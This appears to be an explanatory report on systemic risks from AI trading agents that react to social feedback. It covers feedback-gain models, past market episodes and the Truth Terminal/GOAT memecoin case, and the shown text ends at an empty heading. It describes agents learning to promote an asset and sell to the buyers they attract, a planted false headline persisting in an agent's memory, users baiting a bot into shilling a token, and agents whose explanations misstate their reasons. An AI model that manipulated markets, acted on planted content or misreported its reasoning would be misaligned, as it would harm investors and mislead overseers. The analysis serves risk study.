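# Systemic risks from AI agents that trade and react to social feedback

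## How agents, online audiences and prices are connected

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. Some agents trade shares, currencies or crypto tokens. Some also read social feedback, meaning the replies, likes, followers, mentions and general mood of an online audience of people, agents or both. Some publish their own posts. These activities can form a loop, because trades move prices, price moves give people and agents something to post about, and posts lead to more trades.

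Central banks have begun to study the combined effect that many such agents might have on a market. In *Agents of change*, a speech to a central bankers' forum in June, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) said that agents that respond alike to the same trigger could amplify volatility in times of stress.

### How a price forms

A share's price is the price of its most recent trade. A person or program that wants to trade sends an order, which specifies the asset, the amount and often the worst acceptable price. Unmatched orders wait in a list called the order book. Many of them come from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell so that others can trade immediately. Market makers earn money from the gap between their buying and selling prices.

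Suppose a share last traded at $100. A market maker offers 200 shares at $100.05, and other sellers are waiting with 300 shares at $100.20 and 500 at $100.50. A buyer who wants 1,000 shares immediately takes all of them, pays $100.32 on average, and leaves the last price at $100.50. A buyer of 100 shares would have left it at $100.05. How far the price moves for a given amount of net buying or selling is called price impact, and simple models write it as a straight line:

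r = λQ

Here r is the percentage change in the price, Q is the net amount bought (negative if traders are selling) and λ measures how sensitive the price is to net buying. In the example, 1,000 shares moved the price by 0.5%. A market with a small λ has high liquidity, so people can trade large amounts without moving the price much. In real markets, an order twice as large usually moves the price by less than twice as much, but buying still pushes the price up and selling still pushes it down.

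Market makers also change their offers after a trade. They raise the price after heavy buying because the buyers may know that the asset is worth more, in which case selling to them at the old price would lose money. But a market maker can't see why an order was placed. The buyer may have worked out the asset's fundamental value, which is what the asset is worth given its future income (in a simulation, the experimenter sets this number). Or the buyer may be a noise trader, whose orders carry no information about that value, such as someone who bought because they liked a joke about the company. The market maker raises the price in either case.

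When a large company's share price is inflated, traders who have estimated the shares' fundamental value often push the price back down by selling, though they may run out of money or patience first. A memecoin is a crypto token that generates no income, so traders have almost nothing on which to base such an estimate, and its price depends on how much attention it gets.

Borrowing makes price falls worse. A trader might hold $100,000 of tokens, $80,000 of it borrowed, under a loan agreement that requires the tokens to be worth at least 110% of the debt. If the price falls by 13%, the tokens are worth $87,000, about 109% of the debt, and the lender's software automatically sells them, whatever the trader thinks of their prospects. This forced liquidation has a price impact like any other sale, and the lower price can push another borrower below the minimum their loan requires. Market makers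 may also withdraw their offers to protect themselves, which raises λ when many traders want to sell. The standard example is the flash crash of May 2010, in which US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

### Two kinds of agent

Trading by computer is much older than AI agents. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, reports that many firms already automate most of their trading decisions. An older trading algorithm follows rules that a programmer wrote. It might buy when the 50-day average price rises above the 200-day average, or split a large order into small pieces over an afternoon. Such a program can do damage, but anyone with access to the code can read what it will do.

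In reinforcement learning, a program starts without a strategy. It tries out actions, such as buying, selling or quoting a price, and receives a numerical reward, which in trading is usually the profit. Actions that earned more reward become more likely. After enough rounds, most of them in simulation, the program has a strategy that nobody wrote. The designer chose only the reward, and a reward for profit is the same whether the program made the money by forecasting well or by moving the price in its favor.

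The other kind of agent runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text to read and write language. Its owner gives it a goal in words, perhaps "grow this account, but never risk more than a tenth of it". *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on these systems, describes a repeating cycle. The agent takes in prices, charts, news and other text, and retrieves notes on what it did earlier. It then reasons about what to do, sends an order and stores the result in memory for the next round. Of the 185 studies in the survey, 80 reported a system that produced tradable actions and tested them empirically. Many such tests are backtests, which replay old prices. A backtest can show whether an agent would have made money, but it cannot reveal a feedback loop because old prices don't change in response to a new order.

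The two kinds of agent overlap because developers now use reinforcement learning to tune language models directly on trading rewards (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agent Observability in Finance*).

Ren and colleagues also give the clearest account of how LLM agents differ from older algorithms. They find that existing rules on trading software rest on three assumptions: someone has written down the logic of each decision; the system's state is the firm's own book of positions, which staff reconcile every day; and an approved version does the same thing each time it gets the same inputs. None of these holds for an LLM agent. It explains its decisions in prose, which can misstate why it acted. It keeps memories and beliefs from one day to the next, and these shape later orders. It may also decide differently when given identical inputs, even before the company that hosts the model changes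 it. A reinforcement learner can be as repeatable as any other program once training has stopped, but its logic lies in a large set of numerical weights that no one can read like a rulebook.

### One turn of the loop

In an invented example, a token trades at $1.00 until a single buyer lifts it to $1.04 in quiet afternoon trading. Holders post pictures of their gains, and automated accounts that track large price moves post as well. The platform shows posts with many replies to more people, including people who don't own the token. An agent whose owner told it to look for tokens gaining attention counts the mentions, finds that they have tripled since the morning and that their tone is positive, and buys. Other agents with similar instructions also buy, as do some people. Their orders use up the cheapest offers in the order book and the price reaches $1.07, which prompts more posts.

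The token's fundamental value, if it has one, never changed. The loop also runs downward, when a falling price leads to worried posts and the posts lead to sales. Forced liquidations can add to the selling even if no one reads the posts. A loop grows if each price move is larger than the one before it and dies out if each is smaller.

An agent can enter at three places:

- As a **reader**, it takes in posts and lets them affect what it does.
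- As a **writer**, it publishes posts that people or other agents read.
- As a **trader**, it sends orders that move the price.

Each role has a limited effect on its own. An agent that only reads and writes summaries for its owner leaves the decision to a person, who takes time to make it. An agent that writes posts but has no money to trade can move a price only by persuading others. A trading agent that reads no posts can still continue the feedback loop, because it responds to prices that the posts have moved.

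An agent's ability to both read posts and trade is enough for one post to have lasting consequences. In a hypothetical example from Ren and colleagues, an agent reads an altered headline on day 1 claiming that analysts have upgraded the chipmaker NVIDIA, and it stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and another 1,000 on day 5. A loss prompts a review only on day 9, when the headline is old but the agent still holds the belief.

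An agent that reads, posts and trades can profit by buying an asset, publishing something that makes others buy it, and selling to them, which an agent that only reads or trades cannot do. Nobody has to instruct it to do this. If a reinforcement learner can both post and trade, and its reward is profit, training will strengthen whatever posts happened to come before a profitable sale. An LLM agent can arrive at the same plan by reasoning from its goal, or by noticing in its memory that its popular posts and its good trades tend to coincide.

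The agent's information also gets worse. An agent that posts about a token and then measures the mood around it is partly measuring the effect of its own posts. Replies to those posts, and posts by other agents that read them, may look like independent evidence that it was right. The loop no longer needs a person at any step, so it can run as fast as the software and the platform allow. Truth Terminal, an AI account on the social network X with a crypto wallet and a large following, is the best-known approximation of such an agent.

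### When a loss becomes systemic

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads until a market or the financial system no longer does its job. A market's job is to let people trade when they need to, at prices that bear some relation to value. The financial system's job also includes making payments, holding savings and lending. When an agent buys a worthless token at the top of a craze, its owner loses money and whoever sold the agent may suffer too, but the loss is not systemic if the market keeps working. The token's seller is richer by the amount the owner paid.

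A loss becomes systemic only if it spreads. It can spread through prices, when forced liquidations push down an asset that other borrowers have pledged as collateral, or through lenders, when a borrower cannot repay. It can also spread through liquidity, when market makers pull back and people with no part in the original trade cannot sell. How much people have borrowed to buy an asset or against it, and from whom, therefore matters more than how much its price swings. A memecoin can fall by 95% in an afternoon and harm only its holders, while a much smaller fall in government bonds could do serious harm.

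Systemic problems can also arise without a faulty agent. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported on concerns raised in November 2026 by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. The committee was concerned that widespread use of autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave firms and regulators less time to respond, even if each system did what its owner intended. Testing agents one at a time will miss this problem, because selling early when prices fall is sensible for one agent but ruinous if every agent does it at once.

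### Adoption in late 2026

Professional trading firms use AI widely but let it make few decisions. FMSB found in February 2026 that the most common use was as a component of a larger system, such as a price forecast or liquidity estimate that feeds into conventional trading software under human supervision. It was not aware of anyone using generative AI, the category that includes LLMs, to trade directly. This information comes from the firms themselves, which have some interest in looking careful, but other reports are consistent with it. People preparing for a trade conference in Boston told Barnes (2026), in *FILS US 2026*, that live use in core investment and trading work was still limited, though Barnes warned that firms may publicly describe only the more conservative part of what they are building. In November the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relayed a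 Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide on trades by itself.

The most detailed figures are British. In October the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, published their fourth survey of the industry, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). It drew answers from 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full set of questions, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Among those 105, firms reported the following uses of agents, and one firm could report several:

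| Use of agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Supporting decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carrying out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Acting with conditional autonomy, with human approval for some actions | 22% |
| Starting and carrying out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

The headline figure of 80% of firms having deployed agents therefore includes many systems that only advise, which are not agents under the definition at the start of this section. The 2% is about two firms. No more than 9% used agents for sensitive tasks, such as executing trades or initiating payments, or planned to in the coming year.

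International figures look higher. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 52% of financial firms were at least piloting agentic AI, with 29% in pilots and 23% beyond that stage. More than half of the firms in the sample were fintechs, which adopt AI earlier than banks, and the question covered agents used for any purpose, such as writing code or answering customers. For trading and portfolio intelligence, only 8% had fully deployed AI of any kind, and another 24% were piloting or developing it.

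In late September 2026, the American broker Robinhood began offering trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). A customer picks one of several OpenAI and Anthropic models and gives it instructions in plain English, such as to buy $200 of Ford stock or run a strategy overnight. The agent has its own account, and the customer can cap how much it trades and choose whether to approve each trade. Over 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical version. Robinhood also reported nearly 30 million agent transactions a day on its platform. That is about 200 for each of those accounts, so the count may well include more than orders. The brokers eToro and Public and the crypto exchange Coinbase let customers connect their own agents.

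General-purpose assistants such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse can also spend their users' money, though shopping differs from trading. Breeden said that, as of June, consumers and merchants mostly used agents to recommend purchases, which a person then made. British consumers seem wary of delegating more. In FCA research, 16% used AI to help with their personal finances, mostly to explain, summarise or compare, and they became less willing to use it the more it would do without them.

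## When price moves and posts reinforce each other

Whether a loop of prices and posts grows or dies out depends on its feedback gain, g. This is the further price change, in percent, that a price change of 1% sets off in the next round. When posts carry the loop, the gain is the product of three numbers:

g = (posts per 1% price move) × (net buying per post) × (price impact)

Suppose that a 1% rise in a token's price leads to 40 extra posts, that each post brings in $500 of net buying, and that every $1,000 of net buying lifts the price by 0.025%. The 40 posts bring in $20,000, which lifts the price by another 0.5%, so g is 0.5. If the market had half the liquidity, the same posts and orders would lift the price by 1%, so g would be 1. These figures and those in the next two subsections are invented.

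### From one shock to the final price

With a gain of 0.5, a 1% rise leads to a further 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on. If nobody trades against the move, the total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

as long as g is below 1. A 1% shock therefore ends as a 2% rise when g is 0.5 and as a 10% rise when g is 0.9. At a gain of exactly 1, every round adds another 1% and the price never settles. At 1.2 the rounds get bigger, and the total passes 30% after ten of them. The same arithmetic applies to falls, with selling in place of buying.

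The final move becomes very sensitive to the gain as the gain approaches 1. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a percentage point to the final move, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds five points.

This matters for AI agents because their orders reach the same order book as everyone else's, so their part of the gain adds to the human part. If the human audience supplies 0.6 and agents supply 0.3, a 1% shock ends at 10%, compared with 2.5% without the agents. If the agents' part then doubles to 0.6, perhaps because twice as much money follows them, the total gain is 1.2 and the shock keeps growing. Testing the agents in a market without the human audience would not reveal this, because a 1% shock would grow to only 1.4% before the doubling and 2.5% after it.

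### Traders who push the price back

So far nobody has traded against the move, as traders who have estimated an asset's fundamental value often do. Let m(t) be the gap between price and fundamental value in round t, in percent, and let c be the share of that gap that these traders remove each round. Then

m(t+1) = m(t) + g[m(t) − m(t−1)] − c m(t)

The middle term is the feedback, which depends on the latest price move. The last term is the correction, which depends on the size of the gap.

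To find out when the gap closes, look for solutions in which it is multiplied by the same number z in every round. Substituting m(t) = zᵗ gives

z² − (1 + g − c)z + g = 0

This equation has two solutions, which may be complex numbers. The gap shrinks to zero from any starting point only if both have a size below 1. For a quadratic of this form, that requires g to be below 1 and 1 + g − c to lie between −(1 + g) and 1 + g. Rearranging the second requirement gives the conditions for stability:

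g < 1 and 0 < c < 2(1 + g)

If c, the share of the gap that correcting traders remove each round, is zero, nothing brings the price back to value. If c is above 2(1 + g), these traders overshoot and create a larger gap on the other side. Between those limits, correction helps a great deal as long as the gain, g, is below 1. With a gain of 0.9 and c of 0.1, a 1% shock peaks at about 2.6%, compared with 10% without correction, and the price then returns to value in shrinking swings.

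Correction cannot stabilize a market whose gain is above 1. The product of the two solutions of the quadratic is g, whatever the value of c, so if g exceeds 1, at least one solution must exceed 1 in magnitude. Correction fails because it is also a price move. When traders sell an overpriced token, the falling price leads to worried posts and more selling. With a gain above 1, that selling produces a bigger fall than the correction did, and the price drops below its fundamental value. Stronger correction makes the swings faster but no smaller. For example, if the gain is 1.2 and traders remove half the gap each round, a 1% shock sends the price to 1.7% above value, then 2.7% below it, then 4.1% above it.

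Lowering g itself would help. Fewer posts per price move, less buying per post or more liquidity would each lower it. Some correcting traders add liquidity by leaving standing offers in the order book, which reduces price impact.

The result depends on the assumption that posts respond to the latest price move. If they responded to the gap between price and value, the feedback would directly oppose the correction, and a strong enough correction could overcome it. *A continuous-time Kyle model with price-responsive traders* (2026) has a similar stability condition. Its market is certain to be stable near equilibrium if the pull back to value is stronger than the feedback.

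In reality, g also changes as the loop runs. It falls as buyers run out of money and audiences lose interest, and it rises when market makers withdraw their offers. No price grows without limit, so a runaway in practice is a period in which each round is larger than the last.

### Gains in real markets

Nobody has published a reliable measurement of g for a loop that runs through AI agents and their posts. The best measurements come from a simpler loop in South Korea. *Preying on Leveraged ETFs* (Zhao, 2026) studies funds that promise investors twice the daily return of a single share, or twice its opposite. Such a fund must buy after the share price rises and sell after it falls. For example, a fund that holds $200 of shares, half bought with borrowed money, must sell $20 of them after a 10% fall to restore its 2:1 leverage. It sells near the close, which lowers the closing price and increases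 the amount it has to sell. In this loop, g is the amount the funds must trade per price move, multiplied by the price impact at the close.

Korea's exchange listed 16 of these funds on May 27, 2026, all tied to Samsung Electronics or SK Hynix. Over the following weeks, the gain averaged 0.25 for Samsung and 0.51 for SK Hynix, the latter enough to double a shock. For all but one of the American single stocks in the comparison, it was between 0.03 and 0.10. Zhao estimates that the loop raised SK Hynix's annualized volatility from 100% to 137% over nine weeks. The gain for a given share varied with order size, because a larger order has less impact per dollar than a small one.

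Zhao's work also suggests that price swings can persist even when g is below 1, because the funds amplify corrections as well as shocks. If traders correct a share θ of the pricing error overnight, and the funds multiply that correction by 1/(1 − g) before the next close, the swings stop dying out once θ/(1 − g) reaches 2. Zhao's full model also accounts for how much speculators can absorb, and its calibrations put the threshold for SK Hynix at a g between 0.41 and 0.63.

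Loops in different assets can also feed each other. *The Loop-Gain Matrix* (Woo, 2026) models both the gain within each asset and how much a move in one asset moves another. If two assets each have a gain of 0.6, and a 1% move in either sets off a 0.5% move in the other, their joint gain is 1.1, so the pair is unstable even though each asset looks stable on its own. In Korea, the spillover ran mostly one way, from SK Hynix to Samsung, so it did little to raise the joint gain. But Woo estimates that it accounted for about 41% of the variance in the distortion of Samsung's closing price.

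### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A price forecast affects the price if enough people trade on it. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction, after a 2020 paper of that name by Juan Perdomo and colleagues.

Retraining a forecasting agent on prices that its own forecasts have moved leads to the same formula as the loop of posts. For example, some news might by itself lift a share by 1%, while many traders follow one agent's forecasts. If each percentage point the agent forecasts attracts enough buying to add 0.5% to the price, a forecast of 1% produces a rise of 1.5%. If the developer retrains the agent on that result and similar news arrives, it forecasts 1.5% and the price rises by 1.75%. The forecasts approach 2%, the only forecast that comes true once traders act on it. This equals 1/(1 − 0.5), where 0.5 is the gain. With a gain of 1 or more, every retrained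 forecast would be too low.

At 2% the agent's record looks perfect, although half of the rise is its own effect. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, call this the competence illusion, and argue that it leads institutions to rely on AI more and let their own judgment decay. They built a model of a whole market around performative prediction. Its central quantity is a coupling, r, which plays the role of a feedback gain:

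r = φρβ/λ′

Extreme losses grow by a factor of 1/(1 − r). The symbols have the following meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the value comes from | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | Share of institutions that use AI | Inferred from how similar large investors' quarterly holdings have become | 0.70 |
| ρ | How far AI systems' errors are shared, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely) | Inferred from how closely the returns of AI-using institutions track each other | 0.60 |
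| β | Share of the gap between price and fundamental value that passes into fundamental value in the next period | Inferred from how long such gaps last | 0.28 |
| λ′ | Price impact, adjusted for the feedback | Derived from the model's assumptions | None in the main text |

Unlike the simpler loop, the one with β assumes that a wrong price changes what the asset is worth, for instance because a company whose shares have fallen pays more to borrow. If β is zero, r is also zero, so shared errors still make prices more volatile, but nothing multiplies them.

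Meng and Chen make assumptions about how traders set orders and how market makers set prices, and they assume that every AI system shares one common source of error. Their three estimates are indirect. Meng and Chen acknowledge that the value of β mixes performative effects with ordinary learning, because a gap between price and value may also persist while investors absorb news. A value for φ inferred from similar portfolios does not measure how many firms use AI or how many let it trade unsupervised, which very few did in late 2026.

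From these values Meng and Chen put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. The product φρβ is about 0.12, so this range of r implies a λ′ between roughly 0.34 and 0.78. They also report intraday figures for past crashes, such as an 8.5% fall within 15 minutes during the Japanese share slump of August 2024, but these come from the model rather than from observation. The holdings data are real but quarterly, so they cannot show a loop that runs in minutes.

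A deeper problem with λ′ is that it measures price impact but is in the denominator, so r is lower in a market where orders move prices more. In the feedback loop between posts and prices, higher price impact raises the gain. The paper defines λ as the inverse of market depth, or liquidity, but then treats a fall in λ as a loss of depth, when by that definition depth has increased. The claim that r grows faster than AI adoption depends on λ falling. The model is useful for showing how adoption, shared errors and performative effects could multiply one another, but its range of 18% to 54% is not a measurement of the danger.

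### The flash crash of May 2010

A large, fast price move can happen without a gain above 1. The outside shock may be large, or a moderate gain may amplify it. Four well-known episodes show how hard it can be to tell whether the gain was above 1.

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, according to the official report reproduced in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points before closing down 348.

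The SEC and the CFTC, the two American market regulators, traced the trigger of the May 6 flash crash to an investor who wanted protection against falling share prices. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that a program sold 75,000 stock-index futures contracts at 9% of the previous minute's volume, regardless of price. Volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb, because fast-trading firms were buying contracts and reselling them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Many firms then stopped trading, so each sale moved the price further.

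In a statement quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), CME, the exchange where the contracts traded, objected that the seller's order made up only 1.3% of the day's volume. If the order was that small, it is less likely that one seller caused the crash, and feedback and the loss of liquidity must explain more of the fall.

The futures stopped falling after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds and buyers returned. Until then the fall had been speeding up, as it would with a gain above 1, but a program that kept selling as the number of buyers shrank would produce the same pattern.

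Filimonov and Sornette (2012) tried to measure the feedback more directly in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*. They estimated a branching ratio for American index futures, which is the average number of further price changes that each price change triggers directly. They found that the ratio rose between 1998 and 2010, and that growth in trading did not explain the increase. According to *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), if the ratio is n, one outside event leads to n/(1 − n) further events. This is the counterpart of the formula for g. However, the ratio ignores the size of price changes, and trades can cluster in time for reasons other than feedback.

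AI agents had no documented part in the crash, and neither did social media. The selling program followed a fixed rule.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

A bank run works the same way, with withdrawals in place of price moves. On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank disclosed a large loss on its bonds and a plan to raise capital. Most of its deposits were above the insured limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money before others did. They withdrew $42 billion the next day, according to Axios' *Twitter fueled run on Silicon Valley Bank, new paper finds* (2023).

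Investors seem to have started the Twitter conversation about Silicon Valley Bank. Cookson and Schiller (2023), in *Twitter played a role in the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank*, report that tweets containing the bank's stock ticker jumped at about 9 a.m. on March 9, about two and a half hours before tweets containing its name did.

The best evidence on Twitter's effect comes from other banks. *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) compared banks by how much Twitter users had discussed them before the run. In the version revised in 2025, banks with high exposure lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during the run. Exposure also predicted larger deposit outflows at banks that were already vulnerable. In hourly data, heavy Twitter attention came before share price falls, particularly when posts were widely retweeted. Negative sentiment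 did not amplify the risk. This matters for agents that score the mood of posts, because the amount of attention was the better warning in this case. Exposure was not random, so other differences between the banks could explain part of the effect, though the study controlled for many.

As Cookson and colleagues note, a bank run can be a self-fulfilling prophecy, which makes it an old example of performative prediction. If depositors expect a run, they withdraw their money and cause one. Little counteracts the withdrawals, because nobody profits by depositing money in a failing bank.

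This episode comes closest to a true runaway. Federal Reserve officials later testified that another $100 billion in withdrawals was due to go out on March 10, more than twice the previous day's total. Regulators closed the bank that morning, and two days later the government guaranteed all of its deposits. But the bank's losses were real, and it might have failed more slowly without Twitter, and the record of the run shows no involvement by AI agents.

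### The false tariff headline of April 2025

On the morning of April 7, 2025, share prices were falling because of new American tariffs. In a Fox News interview at about 8:30, the presidential adviser Kevin Hassett gave a noncommittal answer when asked whether Donald Trump would consider a 90-day pause in the tariffs. By 10:11, his answer had become a false headline on X saying that Trump was considering a pause. NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market* (2025) traced the post to an account with about 1,100 followers.

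The timing does not fit the idea that the post alone moved the market. The S&P 500 gained $2.4 trillion in value between 10:08 and 10:18, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*, so the measured rise began three minutes before the post. The account's owner said trading desks had been passing the headline around since 10:09.

The price rise then helped spread the rumor. CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025) describes presenters on the business channel CNBC searching their screens for the cause of the rally. An account with more than 800,000 followers repeated the headline at 10:13, CNBC read it out by 10:15, and Reuters sent an alert citing CNBC at 10:19. This completed the loop from a price move to publication, although it ran through human journalists and traders.

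A White House denial stopped the rally. The index had lost $2.5 trillion by 10:41 and closed down 0.2%. This looks like a large shock with modest feedback. Buyers were responding to the headline's report of a tariff pause, and an actual pause was worth a lot. When Trump announced one two days later, the S&P 500 rose 9.5%. The report was also easy to correct because one authoritative source could settle the question, whereas a memecoin often has no such source.

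Automated trading may well have contributed to the speed, but nobody has documented an AI agent reading the headline and trading on it. Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns* described it as easy to imagine a chatbot such as X's Grok doing so.

### The crypto liquidations of October 10, 2025

Another post, this one genuine, started the largest crypto liquidation on record. At 4:50 p.m. New York time, Trump threatened China with an additional 100% tariff. Bitcoin fell about 10% within minutes and the token Solana fell 40%, according to White's *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown*. Exchanges closed at least $19 billion of positions that traders had taken with borrowed money.

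After that, forced liquidation kept the loop going more than posts did, and market makers pulled back. Bloomberg's *Crypto's biggest crash reveals a market littered with pitfalls* called the loop self-reinforcing, and White called it a "death spiral".

Measurements from one exchange suggest a weaker effect. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) calculates the gain for bitcoin contracts on Hyperliquid, which publishes every forced sale. In the first half hour, a 1% price fall forced about $59 million of sales, and each $100 million of sales lowered the price by about 0.33%. Multiplying the two gives a gain of 0.195, the highest of the day, which would turn a 1% fall into about 1.24%. A second method compared the $644 million of forced sales in the first half hour with the total of $733 million over nearly 16 hours, and implied a gain of 0.12. A runaway loop would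 have produced far more selling after the first half hour.

According to Garcia Seuma, prices fell so far with so little feedback because the initial shock was large, the falling price reached many traders' liquidation points, and liquidity disappeared.

Hyperliquid's emergency arrangements also kept the gain down. A backstop took over 63% of the forced sales without sending them to the order book, including $576 million of the $641 million in the worst minute. The exchange also used auto-deleveraging, which closes some traders' profitable positions to cover others' losses. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) puts the positions closed this way that day at about $2.05 billion.

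Some traders told Bloomberg that auto-deleveraging at the exchanges made the crash worse. This could be true even if the gain on Hyperliquid was low. When auto-deleveraging closes a profitable position that was offsetting a risk elsewhere, the trader may have to sell on another exchange. A measurement from Hyperliquid alone would miss those sales, as well as any liquidations that Hyperliquid's prices set off on other exchanges, so the gain for the whole crypto market could have been higher than 0.2.

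The selling eased once exchanges had closed the most vulnerable positions and low prices brought buyers back. Trump softened the threat two days later. The algorithms that Bloomberg described as seizing control were the exchanges' liquidation programs, which sell by fixed rules. There is no documented case of an AI agent starting the crash or making it worse.

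## Agents with a wallet and a following: the real cases

AI agents have played a documented part in several memecoin crazes. The barriers to entry are low because anyone can issue a token for a dollar or two, and a program can hold a crypto wallet without a bank account.

News reports measure these tokens by market value, which is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens. GOAT has almost exactly a billion tokens, so a price of $0.30 gives a market value of $300 million. Its holders could never have sold all their tokens for that much, because selling would have pushed the price down (price impact).

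### Truth Terminal and GOAT

In March 2024 Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, set two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus model talking freely to each other. The conversations turned to "goatse", an obscene image from the early internet, and produced a mock religion based on it. Ayrey then trained a version of Meta's Llama model on this material and on his own chats with Claude. A coding mistake filled the training data with exchanges in which Ayrey had provoked Claude into refusing, according to Pirate Wires, and the new model behaved like a crude, attention-seeking version of Ayrey. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* reports that he called it Truth Terminal and gave it an account on X that June.

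The journalist Burt Helm writes that the account had a few dozen followers until the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began chatting with it. In July Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, after the bot had publicly asked for money to improve its model and for some financial security. The bot also pitched a token that only people who had engaged with it enough could buy. Squiffs reports in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* that users responded by interacting with the account more. Part of its audience was therefore writing to it in the hope of profit three months before GOAT existed.

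On October 10 the bot posted about Goatseus Maximus, a figure from its mock religion, and promised to "keep writing about it until I manifest it into existence". Someone spent less than $2 to create a token with that name on Pump.fun, a website for making memecoins. Several X users replied to the bot with the token's address and the words "Manifestation complete". The next day the bot endorsed the token by name. CoinDesk's *Crypto Degens Baited an Experimental AI Bot Into Promoting a Memecoin* attributes the endorsement to the token's holders, who had tagged the account constantly until it took up the subject.

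The change doesn't require retraining, although CoinDesk describes the holders' posts as entering the bot's training data. A language model continues the text it is given, so if that text is a stream of mentions of GOAT, a post about GOAT becomes a likely continuation. Ayrey's reply to users who raised concerns fits this explanation. He said that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling" and that he would have to rethink how mentions worked. A branch is one of the continuations that the model can generate from the same starting text.

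Sources disagree about how much the bot decided for itself. Squiffs called the account "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence", and Horowitz and Andreessen (*Truth Terminal*, 2024) called the bot an autonomous chatbot. But Ayrey had said in July that he approved its posts before publication, though he insisted that the thinking and the replies were the bot's own. In an interview with Agnew (*Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*), he described choosing among the branches and steering towards novelty. He also had access to the account and the wallet, so outsiders had no way to tell the bot's actions from his, as was pointed out by Nous Research, an AI company that helped build a bot with provable control of its own account.

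A program that needs a person's approval for every post isn't strictly an AI agent, but the approval may not restrain it much. If every draft promotes a coin, the person can only publish a promotion or publish nothing.

Other people bought GOAT. Blockworks put the combined holdings of Ayrey and the bot at about 0.3% of all GOAT, all of it received as gifts and worth roughly $1.35 million at the time. Promoters of other tokens sent the bot hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of their own coins, hoping it would boost them as it had boosted GOAT. Ayrey said he deliberately kept his holdings low and wouldn't trade on what he knew about the project.

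GOAT's market value climbed for about five weeks. McGrath (2024) reported on it halfway through the rise, in *Solana soars 19% thanks to an AI memecoin frenzy*. It peaked on November 17, according to CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price*. A month after the peak, McGrath (2024), in *Ew*, described it as old news. By 2026 its price had fallen 99% from its peak, according to CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus*.

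| Date | Market value of GOAT | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 10, 2024, at launch | $4,000 | Squiffs |
| October 11, before the endorsement | $1.8 million | CoinDesk |
| October 16 | $300 million | CoinDesk |
| October 24 | $722 million | McGrath |
| November 17, at the peak | about $1.3 billion | McGrath |
| December 19 | $510 million | McGrath |
| 2026 | $14 million | CoinGecko |

Almost all of the dollar increase came after the endorsement, but the token rose more in proportion before it (450-fold) than in the five days after it (about 170-fold). The bot probably contributed to that first rise too, because it had written about Goatseus Maximus before the token existed and had called it "a great meme" on October 10. These figures can't separate the effect of the endorsement from that of Andreessen's fame, the press coverage or the price rise itself. The bot's involvement does seem to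 have set GOAT apart from the millions of other memecoins on Solana, the blockchain where it trades. Blockworks thought that buyers could justify choosing it because AI agents had spent months creating the story behind it.

The market's reaction to a spelling mistake is better evidence of what people were paying for. About a week after the endorsement, the bot misspelled a word, and some followers concluded that a person was writing the posts. GOAT fell from $0.40 to $0.20 within a day, according to BeInCrypto. Ayrey explained that a lightly tuned language model imitates the errors in human text, and the price recovered to $0.33. Other news could have moved the price that day. But if the doubt caused the fall, about $200 million of market value depended on the belief that an AI wrote the posts, and much of it returned because people trusted Ayrey, who was the person best placed to fake them.

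The excitement spread to other assets. McGrath reported that Solana's own currency rose 19% in a week when bitcoin rose less than 1%, though the growth of other financial services on Solana may also have helped. Tokens linked to AI jokes reached a combined market value of more than $2 billion, but the excitement didn't last for most of them. The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* (2024) reported on October 25 that GOAT had lost 17% in a day and Fartcoin, which the bot had also endorsed, more than 30%. Fartcoin recovered and passed $1 billion in December, while GOAT was falling. GOAT's long decline happened because attention moved to newer jokes, not because of a crash or scandal.

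### Moltbook

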